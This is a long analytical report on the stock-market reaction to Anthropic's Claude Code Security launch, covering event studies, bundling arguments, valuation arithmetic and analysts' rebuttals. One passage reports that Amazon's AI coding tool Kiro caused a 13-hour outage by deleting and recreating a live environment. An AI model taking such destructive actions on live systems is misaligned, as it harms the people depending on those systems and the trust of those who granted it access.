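Monday may be worth counting because investors sometimes take days to react to AI news. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, Taboga (2026) compared two releases by Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on the model's adoption had circulated. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17.0% between those two closes. An event study covering only the release date and the next day would have missed the fall.

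Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and shares in its Chinese rival Zhipu AI fell 35.1% between the closes on 15 and 17 July. Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, used market commentary to choose both event windows and calls their exact boundaries "somewhat arbitrary".

The reaction to Claude Code Security began within minutes, so it looks more like the reaction to Kimi K3. But if some investors needed the weekend to work out what the tool meant, a Friday-only window is too short. Adding Monday would capture their selling, but it would also include the effects of the tariff, Citrini and IBM.

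Taboga did not adjust for a benchmark, and he warns that the falls he reports are not upper limits on the effect of the releases, because other news can raise prices as well as lower them. For example, CrowdStrike's shares fell 7.95% on the Friday, but the market rose that day, so their abnormal return against the S&P 500 was lower still, at −8.71%.

### An event study of the COBOL news

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) is an event study covering the same days, but its subject is the COBOL news. Gong, at University College London, used 31 companies, none of them a dedicated security vendor. Eight were service vendors that earn money maintaining or modernising old systems, including IBM, Accenture and Oracle. Sixteen were financial companies likely to depend on such systems, including JPMorgan Chase and the insurer AIG. The other seven, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Snowflake,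 were controls.

Gong used the average return of the seven controls as the benchmark, so the results measure how companies did relative to large software and technology firms. He estimated alpha and beta using returns from roughly 120 to 20 trading days before each event. He dated the main event to 24 February and tried three windows around it.

| Event window | Service vendors (%) | Financial companies (%) |
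| --- | --- | --- |
| 24–25 February | −0.92 | +0.26 |
| 23–25 February | −6.39 | −2.61 |
| 19–27 February | −7.63 | −4.80 |

The vendors' average abnormal return was −6.39% when the window began on 23 February and −0.92% when it began a day later. The difference, −5.47 percentage points, is the abnormal return for 23 February alone. Gong dated the event to the day Reuters reported IBM's fall, which was a day after the fall itself. IBM was one of eight companies in the average, so its loss accounts for at most about 1.6 points of the difference. The other vendors must have fallen sharply too.

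Vendors did worst in all three windows, which Gong presents as a check on the result, but the size of the effect depends heavily on including the 23rd. The difference between vendors and other companies is also uncertain. In a regression across all 31 companies, vendors' abnormal returns were 2.6 points lower, with a t-statistic of −1.95, just short of the usual threshold for significance. A score based on how often companies mentioned terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe" in their filings had no clear effect. Gong calls the exercise exploratory.

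The study cannot show how far Claude Code Security moved security shares. But it does show that on the Monday investors marked down another group of vendors by more than five points relative to software, in response to different news from Anthropic. That makes it harder to attribute CrowdStrike's fall that day to the security tool. The widest window adds four days to the middle one (19, 20, 26 and 27 February), including the Friday of the launch, yet the vendors' total is only 1.24 points lower. Unless larger moves cancelled out, the launch had little effect on these vendors, which fits with Friday's selling being concentrated in security shares.

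### The missing study, and some comparisons

No event study of security vendors' shares around the launch of Claude Code Security appears to have been published by early December 2026. A proper one would need minute-by-minute prices for the Friday afternoon and betas against a software benchmark. It would also have to account for the shares' tendency to move together. Ten security shares falling on the same afternoon are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, because the same investors and funds often hold several of them.

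The closest published work covers other events. *Abnormal Returns of US Cybersecurity Stocks*, a University of Tartu thesis, examines the sector around the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's war in Ukraine. *Stock Reactions to Cybersecurity Product Introductions* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 security product launches between 2021 and 2024 and finds modestly negative abnormal returns on average, with better results for AI products. But it measures the shares of the company launching the product, whereas a study of February 2026 would need to measure how other companies' shares responded to a launch by Anthropic, which had no listed shares.

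In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured how releases of frontier AI models affected other companies' shares. They ranked companies by how closely their share prices follow growth in AI use. Around major model releases, the highest-ranked companies beat the lowest-ranked by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for other known influences on returns roughly halved the gap to 0.9%, so here too the result depended heavily on the benchmark. These are averages over many companies and releases, so single shares such as CrowdStrike will show bigger swings.

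*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 filings in which US companies disclosed a serious cybersecurity incident. The companies' shares lost an average of 3.07% from the close before the filing to five trading days after it, without adjustment for a benchmark. CrowdStrike lost more than twice as much, and JFrog eight times as much, on the day Anthropic announced the limited preview of Claude Code Security. In the study, companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. CrowdStrike and JFrog both fall in the larger size group.

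## Investors' accounts: why a code scanner looked like a threat

Share prices show that investors sold shares in security companies when Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, but not why they sold. The evidence for their motives is mostly what traders, analysts and journalists said after prices had fallen. Those comments don't show why people sold, because commentators often connect a headline to a falling price without having spoken to any sellers. Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, plotted AI companies' announcements against security share prices and warned that the announcement markers show timing, not causation.

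The accounts are also not all independent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Security Tool as Cybersecurity Stocks Fall* and Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI has caused a stock collapse in a new sector* both retell the same Bloomberg article. But the comments do show which arguments were circulating, and the soundness of those arguments doesn't depend on who believed them.

The fear, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s Claude code security release is not bad news for cyber stocks*, was that Anthropic and other AI labs could replace security functions inside companies. A code scanner does not do that by itself. To get from the scanner to the whole sector, an investor had to accept roughly this argument:

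1. AI models find flaws that specialist tools miss.
2. AI companies include the scanner in subscriptions that customers already pay for.
3. Customers drop their separate security tools or insist on paying less for them.
4. The AI companies move on to detection and response, the business of CrowdStrike and its rivals.
5. Security vendors therefore grow more slowly, and have less power over their prices, for many years.

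### Finding flaws that other tools miss

This step is the best supported, and even people with an interest in denying it mostly accepted it. Rapid7, which sells vulnerability management, concedes in *Claude Code Security and the AI Market Reaction* (2026) that AI is displacing existing products on well-defined problems in application security. *AI Resilient Cybersecurity*, by the consultancy Altman Solon, draws on research with more than 50 security chiefs and practitioners and concludes that AI makes scanning easier to replicate.

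Forrester thought the real damage was to static analysis, software composition analysis, and application security posture management tools, which gather and rank findings from several scanners. CSIS also considered these products the most exposed. On launch day, though, investors had little evidence of how large Anthropic's advantage was. Anthropic cited a count of 500 vulnerabilities, which does not show how a commercial scanner would have done on the same code.

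### Forrester's bundling argument

Forrester made the fullest bearish case, which depends more on price than on quality. Its analysts had warned for years that the large cloud providers were building security features to replace specialist products. A provider would add a feature to a service the customer had already committed to spend money on. When the specialist's contract came up for renewal, the customer could ask why it should pay twice, and the specialist had to defend a price that no longer matched what its product added.

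Amazon's cloud business, AWS, did this with GuardDuty, which watches a customer's cloud accounts for signs of attack. Microsoft put Defender for Endpoint, a competitor of CrowdStrike's Falcon, into its enterprise licences. It also launched Sentinel, which collects an organisation's security logs and searches them for attacks. Forrester also cites Google's purchases of the security companies Mandiant and Wiz. Forrester thinks AI companies are now following the same plan and trying to do in months what took the cloud providers years.

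The claim that a bundled product need only be "good enough" follows from the difference in price. Suppose a company subscribes to Claude and pays $200,000 a year for a separate code scanner. If Anthropic adds a scanner at no extra charge, the company can reasonably choose it even if it is worse. To keep the customer, the separate scanner has to be better by an amount worth $200,000 a year to the company. Forrester expects finance chiefs to make this calculation before security chiefs do, and boards to then press for savings.

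Forrester doubts that Anthropic wants the security market, but Claude Code Security could still threaten firms in it. Customers hesitate to use AI-written code they cannot trust, so a scanner helps Anthropic sell Claude Code. Anthropic can therefore afford to earn nothing from the scanner itself, which makes it a difficult competitor for a firm that sells only scanners.

Forrester predicted that customers would increasingly buy one AI development platform with security built in, and that larger companies would buy up the niche vendors. It did not expect scanners to disappear or total security spending to shrink, but it expected the money to go to different companies. In *Claude Code Security and the Future of AI-Driven Cybersecurity*, Fattahi (2026) likewise expected bundling to reduce established vendors' margins.

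The precedents are less frightening than Forrester suggests. CrowdStrike competes directly with Microsoft's Defender. Microsoft's bundling may have cost CrowdStrike customers, but it still became one of the most valuable companies in the sector, with a market value of about $107 billion just before Anthropic's launch. Anthropic's bundle also included much less than Microsoft's, since the scanner was still a limited preview.

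### Whether customers would drop their tools

Security customers seldom leave. PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) put retention rates above 90%. If fewer than one in ten customers leaves each year, the average customer stays for more than ten years. PitchBook says customers stay because replacing core security systems is complicated and risky.

The retention figure is reassuring for a company like CrowdStrike, whose software runs on each of a customer's machines. It is least informative about code scanners, the products most exposed to Anthropic, because a customer can run two scanners side by side for a few months and cancel the one that adds nothing.

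AllMind AI reported a survey by the investment bank Jefferies in which none of 30 chief information officers expected security to be among the main budgets they would cut to pay for AI. The sample is small, and the result is also compatible with Forrester's forecast, because a company can move part of its security budget from a scanning vendor to an AI platform without cutting the total.

Many investors had a broader worry, described by PYMNTS, that companies would "vibe code" their own programs, telling an AI what they wanted instead of buying a product. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) found this idea overstated for most business software. By a common rule of thumb, 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after it is written, in running, maintaining and improving it. Klotz expects companies to keep buying the systems that regulators inspect or that the business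 cannot run without.

Klotz's paper is a conceptual analysis with no data on what companies did, and it deals with a different threat from the one Forrester described. A company that replaces its scanner with Claude Code Security is changing supplier rather than building its own software, and Anthropic does the maintenance. The upkeep costs that discourage companies from building their own software therefore don't protect vendors from a competing supplier.

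Forrester's article gives a better reason for doubt, because it expects AI to find and fix flaws with little human help only in new code that AI also writes and maintains. Most organisations have a lot of older code and won't let a model make large changes to it unsupervised. Scanner vendors had also begun to rank flaws by importance and propose fixes themselves. In the short run, then, customers seem more likely to demand a discount at renewal than to cancel.

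### From scanning code to stopping attacks

The argument applies to CrowdStrike, Okta or Zscaler only if this step is right, and in February it was the step with the least evidence. Many analysts pointed out that Claude Code Security did not stop live attacks. SiliconANGLE suggested a much smaller expansion, in which Anthropic and OpenAI would connect their tools to the systems that release software updates and block any update containing a flaw, a feature many security companies already offered.

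Forrester did predict the larger move, writing that the companies entering code security "will eventually automate triage and detection", the work of spotting intrusions and sorting real alarms from false ones. Altman Solon's research partly supports this, since it lists triage and writing detection rules among the tasks that AI makes easier to copy. But Altman Solon also found that value was concentrating in vendors' own data and in products closely integrated into customers' daily work. In February, Anthropic had a strong model but lacked the stream of reports that CrowdStrike receives from its customers' machines.

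Responding to an attack also requires permission to change live systems. According to Forrester, the *Financial Times* reported on the day of the launch that Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a live environment. Amazon blamed a user for granting excessive permissions. Forrester argued that the permissions mattered only because the AI made a choice no reasonable developer would have made. A customer who has read that story may let a model suggest patches but still refuse to let it shut down servers.

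Forrester called the falls in CrowdStrike, Okta and SailPoint "sentiment contagion", then named detection as the next business that AI companies would disrupt. These claims are in some tension, though both can be true if the threat is real but years away. In that case, some fall in February was reasonable, because a share price reflects the profits investors expect many years ahead.

Investors who feared for JFrog had a much smaller expansion in mind. An article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC argued that customers who found AI security "good enough" might be slower to buy JFrog's security add-ons, and that Anthropic might later start scanning finished software packages, which is closer to JFrog's main business. This could explain why JFrog lost far more market value on the Friday than its existing security products seemed to be worth. Forrester went further and said that AI agents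 "now directly threaten" JFrog's supply chain controls. That claim is hard to reconcile with what the tool did, since it read source code and JFrog mainly manages binaries.

Pessimism returned in April, when Anthropic disclosed how well its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find vulnerabilities. Valens Research wrote that if the model was as good as advertised, a large part of the industry "starts to look replaceable". CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that security shares fell again even though Anthropic was working with security vendors. Janus Henderson's *Project Glasswing*, named after Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos, interpreted that cooperation as a sign of partnership rather than displacement.

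Mythos was strong evidence that AI could find flaws, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would replace the products that stop attacks. Valens inferred the second from the first rather quickly.

### How a small change in expected growth moves a price

Suppose an investor accepts the whole argument, but only as a slight drag on growth. The effect on a share price can still be large. The simplest valuation formula treats a company as a stream of cash that grows at a constant rate for ever:

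value = cash flow / (discount rate − growth)

Cash flow is the cash the company will produce for its owners next year. The discount rate is the annual return that investors demand for holding the share, and it must be higher than the growth rate. If a company will produce $100 million next year, the discount rate is 10% and growth is 6%, the company is worth 100 / (0.10 − 0.06) = $2,500 million.

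| Long-run growth | Discount rate minus growth | Value ($ million) | Change in value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0% | 4.0% | 2,500 | — |
| 5.6% | 4.4% | 2,273 | −9% |
| 4.7% | 5.3% | 1,887 | −25% |

Cutting the growth rate by less than half a percentage point lowers the value by about as much as CrowdStrike fell on the Friday, and cutting it by 1.3 points lowers it by about as much as JFrog fell. This is an illustration, not an estimate of what investors believed. The formula has only one growth rate, while security companies tend to grow quickly at first and slow down later.

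The value is so sensitive because, with 6% growth and a 10% discount rate, 69% of it comes from cash that arrives after the tenth year. Investors could therefore think that a free research preview would cost CrowdStrike nothing in 2026 and still mark its shares down. Weaker pricing power reduces the value more directly. If vendors have to accept lower prices and their cash flow is permanently 9% smaller, the value falls by 9% with no change in growth.

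Even an investor who had doubts about every step might have sold. Suppose she gave each of the five steps a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it were. The chance that all five are true would then be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If growth would slow to 3% in that case and stay at 6% otherwise, the average value of the shares across the two cases is 7% lower than if she had ruled the argument out.

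But the bears' case is weaker here, because a price should move only when beliefs change. A 7% fall would be right for an investor who gave the argument no chance on Thursday and a 17% chance on Friday. Investors who already knew of OpenAI's Aardvark should have allowed for some of the risk before the launch, so it justified a smaller fall for them.

### Explanations that need no view of the product

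Some accounts of the selling don't assume that anyone had judged Claude Code Security. One is that the shares were expensive. In the formula, a high price relative to cash flow means a narrow gap between the discount rate and growth, so a small change in either moves the price a lot. Cutting growth by 0.4 points lowers the value of the company in the example above by 9%, but would lower the value of a company growing at 3% by only about 5%.

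JFrog fits this account well. Its shares rose 112% in 2025, according to Globes. They fell early in 2026, but on the day before the launch they were still about 71% above their level at the start of 2025, which left many holders with gains to protect.

High valuations explain less of the fall in the sector as a whole, which had already been declining for weeks. In *Disrupted or Discounted?*, Gannatti and Kuramshina (2026) reported that by the end of February security companies' share prices were near their lowest relative to sales since November 2020, when their data began. Their employer, WisdomTree, sells a cybersecurity fund, so they had a reason to call the shares cheap. They attributed the fall largely to sentiment, uncertainty about AI, and investors rearranging their holdings to raise or protect cash.

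Selling through sector funds could also have spread the losses. AI Investing Pulse's *The Cybersecurity Stocks Selloff Was Real. The Reason Was Not* (2026) argued that worried investors sold the funds they held because there were hardly any listed code-scanning companies to sell. When heavy selling pushes an ETF's price below the value of the shares inside it, trading firms can buy the fund, exchange it for those shares and sell the shares at a profit. This puts pressure on Okta's shares as well as JFrog's, regardless of what either company makes.

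Fund selling can push down share prices, but the newsletter asserted that it did so that day without giving figures on money leaving the funds. If fund selling had been the main cause, the shares they held should have fallen by fairly similar percentages, but losses on the Friday ranged from 1.5% to almost 25%.

Investors can also sell a whole group of shares directly. Strnad called this a "basket-style reaction" during the software sell-off earlier in February, when JFrog lost 8.4% in an afternoon. He meant that investors were cutting their holdings in an entire segment without considering how each company made its money.

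The best-known comment from a trader came from Dennis Dick, head trader at Triple D Trading. Bloomberg quoted him on the day of the launch as saying that, after steady selling in software, security was "getting a mini-flash crash on a headline". A flash crash is a sudden fall in prices that usually reverses soon after. The fall was sudden, as Dick said, but CrowdStrike's shares had not recovered by Tuesday's close.

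Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Singh on the Monday that the selling was "panic-driven" and "narrative-led". Manthan Shah of the investment firm WestBridge Capital said in April that software investors were "selling first and asking questions later", according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Using AI Give Cybersecurity Stocks a Shot at Momentum* (2026). Shah was recommending security shares at the time, so it suited him to think that the sellers had not done enough research.

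Dick thought it was "rational to be cautious", because people had earlier said the fall in software shares was overdone and prices had kept falling. This reason to sell has nothing to do with code scanning. A trader who expects others to sell tomorrow does better by selling today, even if she thinks they are wrong about the product. CSIS instead defended the sellers by writing that their fears reflected a genuine perception of risk. Forrester called the market's reaction both accurate and overreaching.

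Joseph Gallo, who covers security companies at Jefferies, expected the sector to be among the winners from AI, but Globes' English report quotes him as writing that "headwinds will increase before there is clarity" about AI's effect on cybersecurity. Globes is an Israeli newspaper and may have translated his note into Hebrew and back, so the wording may not be exactly his. According to a summary by GMT8 Press, a weak source, he wrote in another note that AI would leave identity, network and endpoint security largely unaffected. If so, he probably meant headwinds from nervous investors, not from departing customers.

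Uncertainty can lower a company's share price even when investors don't expect slower growth. If uncertainty about AI leads them to demand a return of 10.4% a year instead of 10%, the company in the example loses the same 9% of its value.

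## Analysts' and specialists' judgements: why many called the panic premature

Bank analysts defended security shares almost at once. Barclays wrote that the selling "seems incongruent" because it did not see Claude Code Security as a competitor to any company it covered, according to *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (Suresh, 2026). Brian Essex of JPMorgan called the selling "relatively indiscriminate", according to the summary site Circlo. Analysts at Bank of America, BTIG and Raymond James took the same side, as did most of the chief executives and many of the security specialists whom journalists asked. The strength of their arguments varies, as do their motives for making them.

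### Who was speaking

Most of the analysts had recommended the shares before they fell. JPMorgan rated CrowdStrike, Zscaler, SailPoint, JFrog and Palo Alto Networks "Overweight", its term for a share worth buying. Zakomoldina's *Just a panic?* lists 37 buy recommendations and 19 holds for CrowdStrike, and 31 buys, 14 holds and one sell for Okta. An analyst who told clients to buy CrowdStrike at $420 has a reason to call a fall to $350 a mistake.

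Essex said the reaction "appears overdone" for companies like CrowdStrike, but he also cut his target for CrowdStrike's share price by 19%, from $582 to $472 (Kumaresan, 2026, *CrowdStrike Selloff ‘Overdone’ After Anthropic’s Security Tool Debut, Says JPMorgan*). He attributed the cut to valuation, not to any weakness in the business. The new target was still 35% above Tuesday's closing price, so he thought the shares were undervalued, though worth less than he had previously thought.

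The chief executives, George Kurtz of CrowdStrike and Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks, were defending their own companies. CSIS had no such interest, but a research intern wrote its assessment and relied on press reports. Its description of the selling as "panic-driven" and "narrative-led" repeats what Baird's Shrenik Kothari had told Reuters, so the two don't count as separate opinions on that point. CSIS also took a rebound in the following days as a sign that investors had overreacted, although CrowdStrike's shares had recovered none of their losses by Tuesday's close. Forrester, which sells research to buyers of security products, had no obvious stake in the share prices, but it had predicted for years that big platforms would squeeze out specialists, and the launch fit that prediction.

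Admissions that went against a speaker's own interest are therefore worth more than the general verdicts. There were several.

### Scanning code does not stop a live attack

The most common argument was that the tool works before a program is released, while CrowdStrike's and Okta's products work afterwards. Benzinga reported that Madeline Brooks of Bank of America told clients that tools like Anthropic's were "augmentation layers, not platform displacement". Kramer (2026), in *The cyber selloff proved that Wall Street can’t price tech anymore*, blamed fund managers who cover too many industries. He thought the selling made sense only to someone who treated "AI" and "cybersecurity" as interchangeable labels. Kramer co-founded two security companies, Check Point and Imperva, so he knows the differences well, but he is not impartial either.

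For example, a clerk at an insurance company might receive an email with a link to a copy of the company's login page and type in her password, which an attacker could then use to break in.

| What the attacker does | Would a code scanner have prevented it? | What might stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs in as the clerk | No. The password is correct and the login program works as designed | An identity product that asks for a second proof or distrusts an unfamiliar device |
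| Runs a program on her laptop to search for other passwords | No | Endpoint software that recognises the behaviour |
| Uses an administrator's password to enter a server | No | Endpoint or identity software that notices an unusual login |
| Copies the customer records to a machine abroad | No | A network product that inspects outgoing traffic |

The attacker does not need a flaw in the insurer's code, so fixing every flaw would not stop the attack. The runtime products also have to work fast. CrowdStrike's annual threat report, as summarised in SecureWorld's *Did AI Just Kill Cybersecurity?* (2026), puts the average time between an attacker first breaking in and moving to another machine at 29 minutes.

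The scanner would matter a great deal if the insurer's claims program lacked an ownership check, as the message board described earlier did. The attacker could then read every customer's claim with only the clerk's account, and might never touch a second machine. If the scanner had found the missing check and a developer had added it, the attacker could have read only the clerk's own cases. A scanner could also help by finding an administrator's password that a developer had written into the source code, where an intruder might see it.

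Most of those who addressed how often attacks follow the first story rather than the second sold runtime products. Rapid7 wrote that breaches rarely happen because a company lacked static analysis, but gave no figures. Arora said that basic gaps in visibility and controls, which his company sells products to close, had caused 90% of the breaches its researchers studied, and that customers could have prevented those breaches.

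CTech compared the tool to a home smoke detector, which doesn't remove the need for a fire department. The comparison is fair for 2026, but Anthropic's stated aim was to make code safer across the whole industry, which might eventually reduce the need for other security products. Runtime security would still be needed because passwords would still be stolen, but it might grow more slowly.

The security vendor Penligent gives a better reply on its blog by separating two questions. A security architect asks whether the scanner replaces CrowdStrike's Falcon, while an investor asks whether AI companies have become more likely to take a larger share of security budgets over time. An investor can answer no to the first question and still sell because they answer yes to the second. The argument about live attacks therefore rebuts the idea that Claude Code Security could replace Falcon, which few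 careful sellers can have believed, but it doesn't address the longer-term fear about budgets.

Kurtz tried to settle the first question by asking Claude to build him a replacement for CrowdStrike, and he posted its refusal on LinkedIn. According to American Banker's *Anthropic's AI tool sparks cybersecurity panic*, the refusal explained that a simple script could not reproduce CrowdStrike's monitoring and automated response. That is true but proves little, because nobody feared that a customer would build a rival in one conversation, and a chatbot's answer doesn't show what Anthropic's engineers might build in three years.

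### What established platforms have that a model lacks

The second argument, which does address the longer-term fear, is that an AI company would find it hard to move from code into live defence because the established companies own two things that a better model doesn't provide.

One argument was that large security vendors hold data that AI models lack. Arora made it on 17 February, three days before the launch, in Palo Alto Networks' *PANW Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He said that his company's products blocked more than 30 billion attacks a day and that its security operations software processed 15 petabytes of records. Those records did not exist until the products created them, so no model could have learned from them. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar made the same point about the "petabytes of real-time data" that large vendors gather.

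To stop an attack, a security product also needs control, which means running on the laptop, where it can end a program, or sitting in the path of the traffic, where it can cut a connection. Bank of America's analysts stressed that Claude had neither the sensors to detect an attack nor the permission to isolate a machine, according to Wallstreetcn's *Will AI "kill" cybersecurity platforms?* (2026). Roger Boyd of UBS expected AI companies to release more security products but doubted that they would devote resources to endpoint agents, network gateways or login systems. CrowdStrike has spent years persuading customers to install its software and trust it with deep access to their machines, a process that a capable model shortens only a little.

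Arora and Bank of America added a claim about accuracy. Arora said that language models were no threat until they reached "99%, 99.9% accuracy", because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Bank of America put the requirement for runtime security at about 99.99%. The numbers sound precise, but it is hard to see what they measure. Applied to 30 billion attacks a day, they give:

| Share of attacks stopped | Attacks that get through each day |
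| --- | --- |
| 95% | 1.5 billion |
| 99.9% | 30 million |
| 99.99% | 3 million |

Even the strictest standard would let through 3 million attacks a day, which no vendor's customers would accept. Most of the 30 billion must be crude, automated attempts that simple rules can stop. An AI company entering this market would keep such rules and use the model on the small remainder that needs judgement, as the security companies already do. Neither Arora nor the bank said how often existing products fail on that remainder, so their figures don't show whether a model would do worse.

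John Bambenek, a security consultant, told SecureWorld that AI is "a backward-looking tool" that learns from history, whereas defenders must deal with new techniques. This is the weakest version of the argument, because the flaws Claude had found in open-source code were new to their maintainers. A model trained on the past can evidently find flaws that nobody has recorded.

The data advantage also has limits. A customer owns the records of its own network and can give them to any model. It can't provide what CrowdStrike has learned from thousands of other customers, but its own records may be enough for many investigations. Guy Flechter, whose company Sola Security sells an AI platform to security teams, told SecurityWeek that Claude replaces the "manual glue work" between security products, meaning the reviews and investigations that staff carry out across several screens. Every sensor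 would stay in place, but vendors would lose some of the work they charge for.

UBS thought that AI could put pressure on code scanning and some of the analysis that companies do on their security logs, but not on endpoint, identity or network products. On the earnings call, a Deutsche Bank analyst had told Arora that investors feared language models would "kill" the tools that collect and search logs. Arora replied mainly with the points about accuracy and data. So control looks like a stronger defence than data, and companies that mostly analyse other products' records look less safe than those whose products can block activity.

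CTech cited Google in defence of the established firms. Google had long had an internal AI tool for finding flaws in code, yet it agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, which protects companies' cloud systems. Google evidently didn't think its code tool made cloud security worthless. But the purchase also shows that a rich AI company can get past the barrier Boyd described by buying a company that already has the data, the customers and the position in their systems. Such a deal would benefit the acquired company's shareholders but hurt those of its competitors.

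### Most running code comes from somewhere else

Glenn Weinstein, who runs Cloudsmith, a competitor of JFrog, told SecurityWeek that most of the code companies run comes from "third-party binaries", not from their own developers or AI agents. A tool that checks a company's own source code therefore examines only a small part of what the company runs. BTIG's analysts defended JFrog on these grounds by comparing software to a cake. Claude Code Security improves the recipe, they said, and JFrog makes sure the ingredients aren't poisonous.

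JFrog's *From Prompt to Production* gives the example of the Log4Shell flaw. Log4j is a free component that records what a program does, and a vast number of Java programs include it. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in it in December 2021, companies had to find every program that contained the faulty version, and many couldn't. Some programs included Log4j only because another component needed it, and the company's developers had never chosen it or heard of it. Reading the company's own source code would often have turned up nothing wrong. It helped to have a list of the components inside each finished release, which is the kind of record JFrog sells.

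Some attacks never reach a finished program. JFrog cites Shai Hulud, a worm that spread through npm, the main public library of JavaScript components. It ran as soon as a developer installed an infected package, so the attacker had access to the laptop before a scanner could have read the developer's code. A product that blocks suspicious packages before anyone downloads them can prevent this.

The obvious weakness of the argument is that those binaries are built from source code too. The 500 vulnerabilities Anthropic found were in open-source projects of this kind. If the maintainers fix them, everyone who uses the code benefits. But each fix also creates a new version, and companies then have to find and replace the old one wherever it runs. For at least a few years, a large number of fixes could mean more work for JFrog's products.

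The line between source code and binaries was also a limit of this one product, not of AI. Raymond James soon had to defend JFrog again, this time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to *Raymond James reiterates JFrog stock rating on binary security focus*. It argued that JFrog's strengths were reverse-engineering binaries and securing the software supply chain. A model can learn to reverse-engineer binaries. The supply-chain argument seems likely to last longer, because keeping the authoritative record of what a company has released and blocking releases that break its rules is a different kind of job.

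JFrog, which sells source code scanning as an add-on, agreed with part of the pessimistic investors' argument, though it had little to gain from saying so. It wrote that AI companies would make finding and fixing flaws in code widely available and that, in time, this "may even feel commoditized".

### More software and faster attackers

Kurtz and Arora went further, saying AI would increase demand for security. "If you want to deploy AI, you need security," Kurtz wrote on LinkedIn two days after the launch. Arora had said he was "confused" that investors saw a threat. In his view, each AI agent a company deploys can log in, run programs and make mistakes, so somebody has to watch it. Shaul Eyal of the investment bank TD Cowen agreed, telling Cybersecurity Dive that AI was adding demand for existing platforms rather than displacing their main products.

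There is decent evidence that AI produces more software. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that Claude writes about 80% of the code they merge. William Blair, an investment bank, expected AI coding to produce an "onslaught" of binaries that companies would have to store and track, so it made JFrog its top choice among makers of developer tools.

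The evidence on attackers comes mostly from companies that sell protection against them. CrowdStrike reported that attacks using AI rose 89% in a year, though that figure is hard to interpret without the starting number. It also reported that intruders moved to a second machine 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes then and 29 now. Arora said that complete attacks had become four times faster. The trend is still plausible, and Anthropic wrote in its announcement that attackers would use AI to find weaknesses "faster than ever". Joshua Woodruff, who runs the AI consultancy MassiveScale.AI, said in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Security rollout is an industry wakeup call* (2026) that if Claude could find 500 unknown flaws in public code, an attacker with a similar model could too, and that attackers don't wait for a person to approve the next step.

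On the earnings call, John DiFucci of the investment bank Guggenheim told Arora that he agreed with him about AI, but raised an objection. If AI was so good for security companies, he asked, when would it appear in their results? "It doesn't show up in anybody's numbers yet," he said, allowing for perhaps a couple of exceptions. Arora asked for patience, answering that companies had taken two or three years to move their programs to the cloud and that spending on cloud security had lagged in the same way. Palo Alto Networks' product for protecting AI systems, Prisma AIRS, then had just over 100 customers, compared with more than 65,000 for the company's firewalls.

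Greater demand for security also won't necessarily go to the companies that sell it today. Clinton writes that Anthropic's security reviews had to keep up with the extra code, but he also describes Claude as the main author and reviewer of that code. So Claude met much of Anthropic's new demand, the kind of shift to AI that Forrester predicted for the whole market.

David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd compares the panic to the predictions about radiology around 2016, when AI began to beat doctors on some tests and pundits advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. He says training programmes in diagnostic radiology are now at record levels. The comparison is much more reassuring for people who work in security than for shareholders, because a hospital can employ more radiologists than ever and still buy its software from a new supplier.

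### A limited preview

Few customers could use the tool when the shares fell. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Code Security* described it as Anthropic's first dedicated security product and as limited to application security "for now". ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, considered it significant that the feature was off by default in Claude Code. Customers had signed no large contracts for it, and no security company had reported losing a large contract.

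This argument is right about 2026 revenue, but it is the weakest of the five as a reason not to sell, because a preview normally leads to wider access, as this one did within ten weeks, and AI products were improving quickly. CTech, which had called the selling a reflex, added that its judgement held only at the time of writing and that a real threat to the sector might appear within weeks or even days. The head of the security company Knostic told CSO Online that people who had tried Anthropic's offering two months earlier didn't understand how well it now worked.

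### Which segments were exposed

CSIS and Forrester approached the launch differently but reached nearly the same conclusions. Both thought it threatened code scanning and related tools, but saw no good technical reason for the fall in endpoint, identity and network security shares. The banks mostly agreed, with some minor differences.

| Segment | Companies | Direct exposure in February | Differences of opinion |
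| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code scanning specialists | Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk, Black Duck | High | Snyk disputes that a model can do the whole job |
| Platforms that include code scanning | GitLab | Partial | Bank of America saw pressure; CSIS did not name it |
| Binaries and supply chain | JFrog | Disputed | Forrester and Bank of America against BTIG, Raymond James and Morgan Stanley |
| Log analysis | Parts of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks | None yet | UBS expected some pressure; CSIS expected none |
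| Cloud security | Wiz, Orca Security | Low | Bank of America expected AI to take on some checks for faulty settings |
| Endpoint | CrowdStrike, SentinelOne | None for the main product | Bank of America saw a risk to smaller features |
| Identity | Okta, SailPoint | None | — |
| Network | Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Zscaler | None for the main product | Bank of America saw a risk to smaller features at Palo Alto Networks |

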